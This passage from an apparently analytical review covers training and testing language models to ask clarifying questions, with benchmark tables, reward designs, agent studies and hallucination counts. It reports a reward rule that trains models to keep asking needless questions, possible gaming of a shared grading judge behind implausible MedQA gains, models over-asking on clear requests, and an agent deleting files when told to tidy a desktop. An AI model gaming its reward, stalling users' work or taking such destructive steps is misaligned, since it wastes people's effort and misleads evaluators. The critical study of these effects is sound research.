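| Asks about the whole list | 1.0 |
| Gives a right answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Asks another question on the last turn | −2.0 |

For the patient with chest pain, the list has four items: age, medical history, how suddenly the pain began, and the ECG findings. If the model first asks about age and history, it scores 0.8. If it then asks about the onset and the ECG, it scores another 0.8, not 1.0, because the rule counts only the items in the latest question. A correct diagnosis on the third turn scores 1.0, for a total of 2.6. A model that gives the same correct diagnosis immediately scores −2.0.

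The rule can also reward unnecessary questions. Suppose the model asks about all four items at once and gets complete replies. Taken literally, the rule still deducts 2.0 if the model answers on the second turn, but only 0.8 if it asks something irrelevant. Repeating the first question would earn another 1.0. If the training applied the rule this way, it taught the model to keep asking questions until its turns ran out.

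Zhao and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on conversations with missing details and another on conversations with false premises. Each version attempted each of its training conversations eight times, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

### What the training improved

The table gives percentages. "Needless" is the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one more question after covering the whole list.

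| Model | Missing details: right | Coverage | Needless | False premises: right | Coverage | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 44.3 | 18.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5 | 67.9 | 3.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 21.0 |
| Trained on false premises | 61.7 | 80.7 | 14.1 | 54.8 | 89.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 11.8 | 0 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 0 | 84.0 | 74.9 | 2.5 |

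Training on missing details nearly doubled accuracy on incomplete questions and more than tripled coverage. The improvement carried over to a separate set of maths problems that each lacked one fact, where accuracy rose from 32.0% to 53.9% and coverage from 37.9% to 83.5%. The trained model still scored higher on AskBench's incomplete questions with a different model as judge.

But the model had also become better at answering complete questions. Its average accuracy on the four original tests rose from 56% to 74%, so better questions can't account for the whole gain. The clearest evidence that asking helped comes from maths. Accuracy rose only from 76% to 78% on complete maths problems, but from 42% to 73% on incomplete ones, while coverage rose from 34% to 83%.

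Gemini got 56.7% of the incomplete questions right but obtained all the missing details in only 12.4% of its conversations. Some of those details weren't needed, and models can often guess an answer without the missing facts, as Huang and colleagues' clinical cases showed.

The results for false premises are weaker. The model trained on false premises corrected every false claim in 89.4% of conversations, but got only 54.8% of the answers right. The model trained on missing details was more accurate, at 62.8%, and Gemini reached 84.0% without this training. In maths, the specialised model's coverage rose from 36% to 91%, but its accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%. After correcting a false step, the model still has to solve the problem, which a small model often can't do. The untrained model also seems to have solved many problems without mentioning the false claims.

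Almost half of the specialised model's conversations contained a needless question, as did 69% of the medical ones. A sample dialogue in the paper suggests why. A user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The assistant corrects the mechanism, then asks whether the user really meant metformin. The user had already named the drug, so the assistant could have corrected the claim and answered in the same message. But the scoring favours asking for needless confirmation, because the reward deducts 2.0 for answering on the first turn and, under the judge's general instructions, a point is settled only once the user has provided or confirmed it.

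Training on written examples was less successful. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate good conversations about missing details, its accuracy on incomplete questions rose to only 42.5%, and its score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, fell from 0.526 to 0.247. Reinforcement learning raised the HealthBench score to 0.606.

### Scores that need another explanation

A stricter version of the test allowed two turns and required the first to contain only questions. Gemini's accuracy on false premises fell from 84.0% to 1.0%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 73.0% to zero. Gemini answered on the first turn in 387 of 400 conversations, which broke the rule regardless of the answer's quality. It got four of the 400 right. If only conversations that followed the rule could count as correct, it got 4 of those 13 right. The near-zero scores therefore mostly measure whether a model waits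 before answering. A model that immediately corrects a user's false statement and answers the question has usually done what the user needs.

The trained models were better at waiting before they answered. Under the strict rule, the model trained on missing details got 27.1% of the incomplete questions right, and the model trained on false premises got 26.0% of the false-premise questions right.

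The 7B model trained on false premises improved sharply on ordinary, complete questions. Its MedQA score rose from 65.3% to 99.2%, above Gemini's 94.3%, and its GPQA score rose from 30.9% to 78.1%, above GPT-4.1's 70.1%. These gains are strange because learning to correct false claims is unlikely to teach a small model that much medicine and graduate-level science. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the MedQA score.

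The gains may have come from training data that contained some of the test questions or close variants. Zhao and colleagues used a different collection of medical questions for training, but medical exam questions often overlap. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write answers that the judge accepts. The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the tests, so a weakness in it could have raised both the rewards and the test scores. The results fit this second explanation fairly well. The big gains were on MedQA, GPQA and BBH, while accuracy fell from 76% to 72% on Math500, where the judge checked whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. The same model also answered only 56.6% of the MedQA questions with false premises correctly, although the premises may have misled it.

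The researchers compared three judges on 50 conversations about missing details, and the judges agreed on the final answer at least 96% of the time. This is reassuring about the main results, but it doesn't test the MedQA score. A short program that compares the model's chosen option with the correct letter would show whether the judge had misgraded the answers. If the score held up, the next step would be to search the training data for overlapping questions.

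### Training that makes models ask too much

On IN3, a separate set of tasks, untrained Qwen asked clarifying questions on about 65% of the vague requests and answered all the clear ones directly. After training on missing details, it asked on about 94% of the vague requests but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly. The version trained on false premises asked on every vague request and answered half of the clear ones directly. The percentages are all multiples of 1/17 for vague requests and 1/8 for clear ones, so the test probably had only 17 vague and 8 clear tasks. If so, the drop from 100% to 50% means the model asked needless questions on four clear tasks.

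CollabLLM had the same problem in a larger test, Abg-CoQA, which contains questions about a passage. Training for future turns raised the share of ambiguous questions that the model asked about from 16.3% to 52.8%, but direct answers to clear questions fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. Li and colleagues report that 22% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. At that rate, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 116 ambiguous questions and 216 clear ones out of every 1,000. Training would therefore triple the number of requests for clarification, but raise the share that are justified only from 32% to 35%.

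An unnecessary question wastes time and may also make users check the response less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. Among these users, mistakes about something the assistant had asked were more likely to go uncorrected than other mistakes. This is worrying for a model that asks in most conversations and is right in only 55% of them.

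AskBench's training has an obvious gap here. Every training conversation starts with a faulty message, so the model never earns a reward for recognising that a message is fine. Li and colleagues fill this gap by including clear questions and adjusting the reward:

| Message | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A second reward measures whether the question was useful. A fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the right answer is with and without the user's reply, and the reward is higher if the reply makes the right answer more likely. For example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The question "Could you provide more context?" gets a low reward because the user only repeats the request. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?",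 the user gives the year, which leads to the right figure.

Trained with both rewards, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score of 0.795 and asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Without the first reward, it asked on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the second, it still asked on 76%, but its answers after asking were worse. A model trained only on sample conversations never asked. On two sets of general questions it hadn't trained on, the model trained with both rewards asked only 6% and 9% of the time.

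Asking for clarification on 26% of clear questions is still a lot when only 16% of all questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen would ask for clarification on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so only 39% of its requests would be justified. The same method worked much better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous questions and 3% of the clear ones, so 83% of its requests would be justified. These figures come from single training runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

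Li and colleagues argue that AskBench's approach doesn't scale because every training question needs its own list of missing details. But a language model can write those lists, and Li and colleagues' own method requires each question to be labeled as ambiguous or not. Both methods train models with simulated users who cooperate and know what they meant.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy used only examples to train Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a program that knew which item the customer wanted and always asked the most useful question. The trained model asked a question in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it chose the right item 99% of the time. But deciding whether to ask was unusually easy, since a list with one item shows that no question is needed. Further training with two common reinforcement learning methods made the results slightly worse, mainly because the models stopped asking too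 early when they needed several questions.

Their own method, BACE, keeps the trained model fixed and has it write both a question and an answer at each turn. A small added component then chooses which one to send, based partly on how many items are still possible. BACE scored 0.940, about the same as imitation's 0.938. It learns from a reward that includes a penalty for each question, so a developer who wants fewer questions can raise the penalty and retrain the component. Imitation doesn't take the penalty into account, so the developer would need new examples.

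## Checking instructions before an agent acts

An agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run programs, query databases or place orders. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may already have changed something. In an example from OpenAI (2025), a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

A wrong assumption does more harm when a model acts as an agent, because the agent may build on it for an hour before anyone looks, or take a step that nobody can undo. But a question also causes more delay, because the work stops until a person replies. If an agent asks something just after the user has left for lunch, the work stops for an hour, even if the question was a good one.

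### What an agent can find out by itself

Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can often settle a doubt by looking.

| Request | What the agent can check | What only the user can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug, with no file named | Search the code and reproduce the error | What the program should do instead |
| List the date of each insurance claim | Which date columns the database has | Whether they want the date the claim was made or settled |
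| Find elderly people | Which ages the database records | The age at which "elderly" starts |
| Cancel my subscription | Which subscriptions are active | Which one they want to cancel |

The third request comes from *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a test of database queries in which "elderly" means over 80. A database can record everyone's exact age without defining "elderly". The organisation's documentation might define it, so the agent should check there before asking the user.

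*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents rate their confidence in the next action separately from their uncertainty about the request, and reports that this improves their decisions about when to seek clarification. The separate ratings can also help an agent choose its next step. An agent that is unsure about its action can read more or run a test, while one that is unsure about the request should ask the user, unless a document answers the question. Reading is normally safe, and the agent can test changes on a copy.

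### Software tasks with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents handle incomplete software tasks. It used 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, and human reviewers had judged every report clear enough to solve. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user who had the full report and knew which files needed changing. Automatic tests checked whether each fix worked.

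All six models solved more problems when they could ask questions, up to 74% more, but none did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-report success rate, Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The paper gives 89% for Claude Sonnet 4, but its figures for that model conflict. One table implies that it solved about 62% of the short reports after asking, while the text gives a rate of 46% or lower.

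In this experiment, the prompt required the agents to ask questions. In a second one, each agent got either a short report or a full one and could choose whether to ask. The table shows how often each agent asked, in percent, when the prompt only permitted questions and when it described them as critical to success.

| Model | Permitted: short report | Permitted: full report | Critical: short report | Critical: full report |
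|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the stronger prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 asked more questions when they were needed and fewer when they weren't. Llama asked about nearly everything, Deepseek-v2 mostly stopped asking, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

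Missing details are probably harder to notice in real reports than in these shortened ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally incomplete reports contain more code, error messages and file references. They also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would have counted as not asking, even though reading first seems to be the better habit.

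The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked questions immediately, often about details that were in the code, and many of Deepseek-v2's questions were too technical for the user to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information (0.171 and 0.179 on a measure of how much the replies added to the report).

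When Qwen 3 Coder learned from the user which files to change, it still searched for them. It solved 52% of those problems and 55% of the ones where it hadn't learned the location. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with the location and 38% without it, but it learned the location for only 9% of problems, and those may have been easier. Many real users wouldn't know which file to change.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved more problems when it could ask questions, but it took more steps, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

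### One stop or several

Every question halts the work, so an agent should ask for what it needs in as few stops as possible. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how well 11 coding agents do this. They made three faulty versions of each of 750 programming problems, for 2,250 tasks. One version leaves out the goal, another leaves out technical requirements, and the third replaces an exact term with a vague one. A scripted user gives a fixed reply to each expected question. For example, if the agent asks about order, the user says to sort the list in descending order.

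These are the results for four of the agents:

| Agent | Missing requirements obtained | Average turn on which it obtained them | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 | 0.722 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 | 0.605 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 | 0.365 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.6 | 0.290 |

The combined score gives a requirement full credit if the agent obtains it on the first turn, 0.63 on the second, 0.5 on the third and nothing if it never does. It therefore accounts for missed requirements, which the average turn ignores. Aider missed 60% of the requirements, but its average turn is almost as low as GPT5-Coder's.

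GPT5-Coder tended to ask for all the missing details, such as the sort order and data type, in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the data type first and about the sort order only on the third turn. Huang and colleagues found that separate turns work better when one reply determines the next question. The sort order and data type don't depend on each other, so asking about them separately adds a turn without any benefit.

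Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with and without the missing information. It solved 89.0% of the problems when given every clarification and 8.9% when given only the faulty versions, and it did worst with vague terms, at 6.7%. The percentages for each type of fault are multiples of 1/164, and the older HumanEval collection has 164 problems, so the test probably left out the newer, harder problems that make up most of ClarEval. Because the test supplied the clarifications directly, the 80-point gap is the most that perfect questions could gain on these tasks, and an agent that has to find the right questions would gain less.

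### Finding the right column

A database agent can notice that a request is ambiguous and still ask the wrong question. *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) replaced exact terms in questions from two standard collections, Spider and BIRD, with terms that fit several columns or none. For example, "region" in a wine database could mean the county, the state or the appellation.

In tests, AmbiSQL, a system that detects ambiguity in database questions, flagged at least 98.9% of the questions with ambiguous column names. But when a question had one ambiguous term, it identified the right term and columns only 58% of the time on Spider and 50% on BIRD. With two ambiguous terms, this fell to 20% and 5%. An agent that offers the user the wrong columns to choose from interrupts the work without resolving the ambiguity. The reported results also cover only ambiguous requests, so they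 don't show how often the system would ask needless questions.

In another test, models read scripted conversations that already contained a suitable question and the user's reply, then wrote the database query. On Spider, GPT-5 got 79% right after detailed replies, 63% after very short ones, such as "County", and 70% after unhelpful ones. When the user gives an unhelpful reply, such as "I don't know", the correct response is that no query can be written, so a model scores by abstaining.

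Some of the errors after good replies may occur because the model couldn't write the query. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) addresses this by first giving an agent every clarification and keeping only the tasks it then solves. Failures on the tasks that are kept are more likely to come from poor questions.

A model can detect a request for a column that doesn't exist by checking the list of columns, without asking the user. When a Spider question referred to one such column, GPT-4o correctly declined to write a query 99% of the time and GPT-5 83%, but Llama 3.3 only 44%.

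### A tool call with a missing value

A tool needs specific inputs, called parameters, and often accepts only certain values for each. This makes it easier to estimate how useful a clarifying question would be. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) use these values in SAGE-Agent, a system they describe in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*.

1. The model lists the tool calls that might fit the request and marks any parameter it can't fill in.
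2. It estimates the probability that each call is right. A missing parameter with four possible values, for example, gives each value a probability of 1/4.
3. It scores each possible question by how much the reply should raise the probability of the best call, minus 0.5 for every earlier question about the same parameter.
4. It asks the best question, unless the score is less than a tenth of the best call's current probability. In that case, it makes the call.

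Suppose a user writes "cancel my subscription" to a company that sells music, video, news and cloud storage. The cancellation tool requires the name of the service. Each service has a probability of 0.25, and a clear reply would raise one of them to 1, so a question scores 0.75. But the agent can check the billing records before asking.

| Active subscriptions | Next step |
|---|---|
| None | Tell the user, and don't call the tool |
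| Music | Cancel it, and say which one it was |
| Music and cloud storage | Ask "Music or cloud storage?" |

In the last case, each service has a probability of 0.5. The question scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, above the threshold of 0.05, so the agent asks. Suppose the user replies "the monthly one", but both are monthly. A second question about the service now scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the agent stops asking and cancels one at random. The penalty keeps the agent from asking repeatedly, but the rule ignores the consequences of a wrong call. Before an irreversible step, the agent should ask again in different words, perhaps mentioning the prices, and cancel nothing until it knows which service the user means.

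The harm from a wrong call also matters when one value is much more likely than the others. Suppose the usage records make it 90% likely that the user means music, the user's reply would always be right, and stopping to ask reduces the value of the outcome by 0.3, where a correct call is worth 1. By the earlier formula, asking is better if 0.1 × (1 + *L*) is greater than 0.3, so the loss *L* from a wrong call must be above 2. Someone who loses their music subscription by mistake can sign up again, so the agent can reasonably cancel it and say what it did. If the records instead made cloud storage 90% likely, and cancelling it would delete the user's photos, the agent should ask.

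Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on requests about documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. With GPT-4o as the model, it got all the parameters right in 59.7% of its tool calls on ambiguous requests and asked 1.4 questions per task. An ordinary agent with the same information about the tools in its prompt reached 55.7% with 2.6 questions, and one without that information reached 42.9% with 2.7. Suri and colleagues report these gains as 7% to 39%, in relative terms. SAGE-Agent's main advantage over the better of the two ordinary agents was that it asked about half as many questions.

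It still asked 1.1 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed. A list of possible values can't prevent these unnecessary questions if the model misses a value the user has already given.

The same probabilities can help train a model. Suri and colleagues multiplied the reward for a tool call by the model's confidence in it, and the reward for a question by one minus that confidence. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model then chose correctly between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly 65.2% of the time, up from 36.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary rewards reached 45.1%. These are the best of three training runs, so typical results may be lower.

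### What developers ask for

The April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, treats deleting a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop as a case of pursuing the wrong goal. To prevent this, the model should work out which of its actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask about them "as appropriate". Whether to ask therefore depends on the action rather than the wording. "Clean up" is equally vague whether the agent sorts the files into folders or deletes them, but the user can easily undo only the sorting. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide when to ask.

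In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It considers this a safety measure that complements permission systems.

Asking for permission is easy to confuse with asking for clarification. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, needs the user's approval to run commands, edit files or read files outside the starting folder, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. But a user who approves a command sees what the agent is about to do and may not see the assumption behind it. Many users also stop checking each action. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

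### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude asked far more often than the agents in Ambig-SWE did by default, but Claude Code is a finished product, and features such as a mode for agreeing on a plan first encourage some of the questions.

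The most common reasons why Claude stopped were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is clarification in the narrow sense, although a choice between approaches can also reveal what the user wants. As for the second reason, an agent with the right tools could run some of those tests itself.

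The study can't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and the interruptions suggest that Claude also failed to ask some that were needed. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude could have asked about some of these details, but users may have thought of others only when they saw the work. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

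In this data, Claude Code usually had little time to build on a wrong assumption, since half of its turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn.

Irreversible steps, such as sending an email to a customer, were also rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible in a separate sample of almost a million, made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. If these steps were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, so an agent that answers customers' emails needs a much stricter rule about when to ask than one that edits code in a test folder.

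## Whether checking by dialogue reduces hallucination

Most of the experiments described so far measure how often the final answer was right or how many missing details the model recovered. Few count false statements, and accuracy is a poor substitute for that count. For example, a model that used to abstain on 100 questions and now gets 60 right and 40 wrong is more accurate but also hallucinates more. Even when false statements become rarer after a dialogue, the user's replies may not be the reason.

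### Why a score can rise

A model that asks the user a question may score higher because the reply contains information it needed, which is the intended effect, or because writing the question and reading the reply uses more computation. In the second case, it might have done as well by thinking for longer. The test's wording can also raise the score. If the model is told that the message is incomplete, or is required to ask a question first, as in the strict version of AskBench, it no longer has to notice the fault itself.

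Abstention can raise accuracy more than clarification does. Baan and colleagues, whose method lets a model answer, ask or abstain, also gave each model clarified versions of the ambiguous questions at the start. Dialogue had the higher accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, even though at best it provides the same information later. Qwen3-8B got 33.1% of the original questions right, 33.7% of the clarified ones, and 60.2% with its best dialogue prompt. Since clarification alone added only 0.6 points, most of the gain must have come from leaving the questions on which the model abstained out of the accuracy score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, clarification added 9.6 points and the best dialogue only about one more, so missing information was a much bigger part of its problem.

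### A fair comparison

An experiment can separate these causes by giving the same messages to the same model in four arms, or conditions:

1. The model answers at once.
2. It checks its answer privately and abstains if the check fails.
3. It asks the user where it sees a need, then runs the same private check.
4. It gets every missing detail in the first message, then runs the same private check.

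In this invented example, 600 of 1,000 messages are complete and 400 lack a detail. The model is right 80% of the time when it has all the details and 45% of the time when one is missing. The private check catches half of the wrong answers to complete messages, but only 50 of the 220 wrong guesses about incomplete ones, because a model can make the same wrong assumption every time. The check also discards a few right answers. In the third arm, the model asks about 300 of the incomplete messages and 60 of the complete ones, and 200 of the replies supply the missing detail.

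| Arm (invented numbers) | Right | False | Abstained | Questions | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer at once | 660 | 340 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Private check | 626 | 230 | 144 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Dialogue and private check | 693 | 165 | 142 | 360 | 2.7 |
| 4. All details and private check | 760 | 100 | 140 | 0 | 2 |

False answers fall by more than half, from 340 in the first arm to 165 in the third. The private check alone prevents 110 of those 175 false answers, and the questions prevent the other 65. A study with only these two arms would attribute the whole reduction to dialogue. The 65 are half of the 130 false answers that the model could have avoided with every detail from the start, and preventing each one took between five and six questions, or 360 in total. The last 100 false answers come from information the model lacks, and no clarifying question would prevent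 them.

The test has to include complete messages, because without them nobody would see the 60 needless questions. The prompt should also be equally neutral in every arm. When answers are long, the researchers should count false statements instead of wrong answers. They should include false statements in the model's questions, such as the implication that a film has several adaptations when it has one.

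No published study appears to run all four arms and count false statements. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested part of this design in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed between 1 and 15 details from descriptions of photographs and had Qwen3-8B reconstruct each description with the help of a simulated user. The model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details without asking anything and 27.7% when it asked one question per detail. After training, it recovered 78.2%. Questions therefore closed about 15% of the gap between the no-question result and full recovery before training, and about 75% afterwards.

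Pranav and colleagues also tested the trained model without questions, which let them check whether it had merely learned to guess typical details. It recovered only 13.6% of the details that way, so guessing did not explain its results. But when the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less. The details were things like the colour of a car in a picture that someone wanted, so the experiment measures recovered intent and gives little evidence about false claims.

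### Counting false answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) give the most direct count in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five open models, each in a complete and an incomplete version. One complete question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version asked only "Of which tribe was this chief?" They prompted the models for accurate, concise answers without hinting that anything might be missing. Two people graded the replies. Nobody answered the models' clarifying questions, so the last two rows of the table are projections from the first two.

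| Condition | Right | False | Asked or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Incomplete question, first reply only | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| Incomplete, if the model always guessed (projected) | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Incomplete, if the user answered every question (projected) | 52.3% | 47.7% | 0% |

On the first reply, incomplete questions led to slightly fewer false answers than complete ones, but only because the models responded to a third of the incomplete questions with a question or a refusal. When the models did try to answer, their error rate was 52.0% on incomplete questions and 39.1% on complete ones.

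The third row assumes that the models would have been wrong just as often on the questions they didn't answer. The fourth assumes that every reply supplied what was missing and that the models then did as well as on complete questions. On these assumptions, dialogue lowers the share of false answers from 52.0% to 47.7%, about a third of the way to the 38.5% for complete questions. The reduction isn't larger because the models asked only about a third of the time. The true effect might be larger, since some of the shortened questions still gave strong clues to the answer and the models probably asked when they had the least information, where guesses would have been wrong more often than average.

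Unhelpful replies would shrink the effect. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested systems that ask one question before a long search. The simulated user gave no usable information in reply to roughly two-thirds of the 518 clarifying questions. In many cases, the system asked for a city or province when the user had no particular place in mind. If a third of the questions in Sadi and colleagues' experiment had got a useful reply, and the models had guessed on the rest, the share of false answers would have fallen only from 52.0% to 50.6%.

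Users could not have told which answers were guesses. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think", and the models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27% and 22%). They mentioned the missing context or said what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

Sadi and colleagues also found a serious problem with their own labels. The two graders agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample, but both had marked replies as wrong answers when they only asked for clarification. The researchers changed 247 labels, 238 of them for incomplete questions. Without these changes, the measured rate of false answers to incomplete questions would have been nearly twice as high. Graders can therefore agree and still be wrong if the grading scheme has no category for clarifying questions.

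The experiment is small, and 14 of its questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even some "complete" questions were missing information. But its paired design makes it better evidence of cause than logs of ordinary use. According to Sadi and colleagues, *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) analysed 369,837 queries and found more hallucination when the query was underspecified. But people may ask vaguer questions about harder subjects, and the logs can't separate the effects of vagueness and difficulty. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) rewrote underspecified questions in existing tests and found that models became more accurate. That result supports the fourth arm of the comparison, but it doesn't show whether a model would have got the same details by asking.

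### Checking without the user

Private checks can remove many false answers to clear questions. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train models to do this with a method called VeriFY. Before the trained model replies, it works through these steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes a question that tests the draft, for example by rephrasing the original question or asking about something the draft implies.
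3. It answers the test question.
4. It answers the original question again.
5. It gives the answer if the two versions support each other, and abstains if they don't.

Some drafts in the training examples are false, and a model that imitated them would learn the falsehoods. VeriFY therefore doesn't train the model to reproduce the false passages. It keeps them in the examples, so the model still learns what to do after a false draft.

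Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY reduced hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3%, while recall, the share of questions a model can answer that it still answers, fell by 0.4% to 5.7%. The models had 2 to 12 billion parameters and answered short factual questions. Self-consistency is a simpler check that needs no training. The model answers several times and abstains if the answers disagree. These are the results for two of the models on trivia, in percent.

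| Model and method | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, no check | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no check | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, VeriFY | 52.2 | 19.1 | 28.7 |

The reduction works out at 55% for Gemma-2-9B and 76% for another model in the study, so it is unclear where the headline range comes from. The reduction comes from the models declining to answer, and neither gives more right answers than before. VeriFY's advantage over self-consistency is small for Gemma-2-9B but very large for Qwen2.5-3B, which with self-consistency declined to answer most of the questions it could have got right.

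Checking a draft answer against documents can allow a system to correct a false claim instead of dropping the answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that compares each claim in a draft with heart-disease guidelines and rewrites the claims it rejects. Its first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and the corrections kept roughly nine-tenths of the false content out of the final answers. But among 160 cases that the researchers audited, the system repaired 38 hallucinations and turned 15 correct claims into false ones.

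Access to sources reduces hallucination even in the strongest models. *HalluHard* (2026) counts hallucinations in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and code, and reports rates of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without web search and about 30% with it.

These methods and clarifying questions mostly prevent different errors. If a user asks who won the US Open and means the men's event, VeriFY and a web search may both confirm the name of the women's champion. A 53% reduction from self-checking is therefore not directly comparable to a reduction from dialogue.

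### What happened with the public

Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, show how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. Participants had to name conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The table shows how often the models named at least one relevant condition.

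| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, the share fell by about 26 percentage points because the model got the case through a conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's own answer.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a language model, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time on their own, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

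Incomplete and misread messages explain part of the first loss, but small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent the model very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care.

The second loss came when users had to choose among the conditions the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than random. Better questions might help a little here too, if they let the model rule out some wrong conditions before naming them.

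The study didn't compare models that asked questions with models that didn't, so it can't show how much accuracy checking would have recovered. A newer model might ask more questions and misread less, but more medical knowledge alone would not be enough, because these models already got nearly every case right when given the whole scenario.

### Systems that question patients

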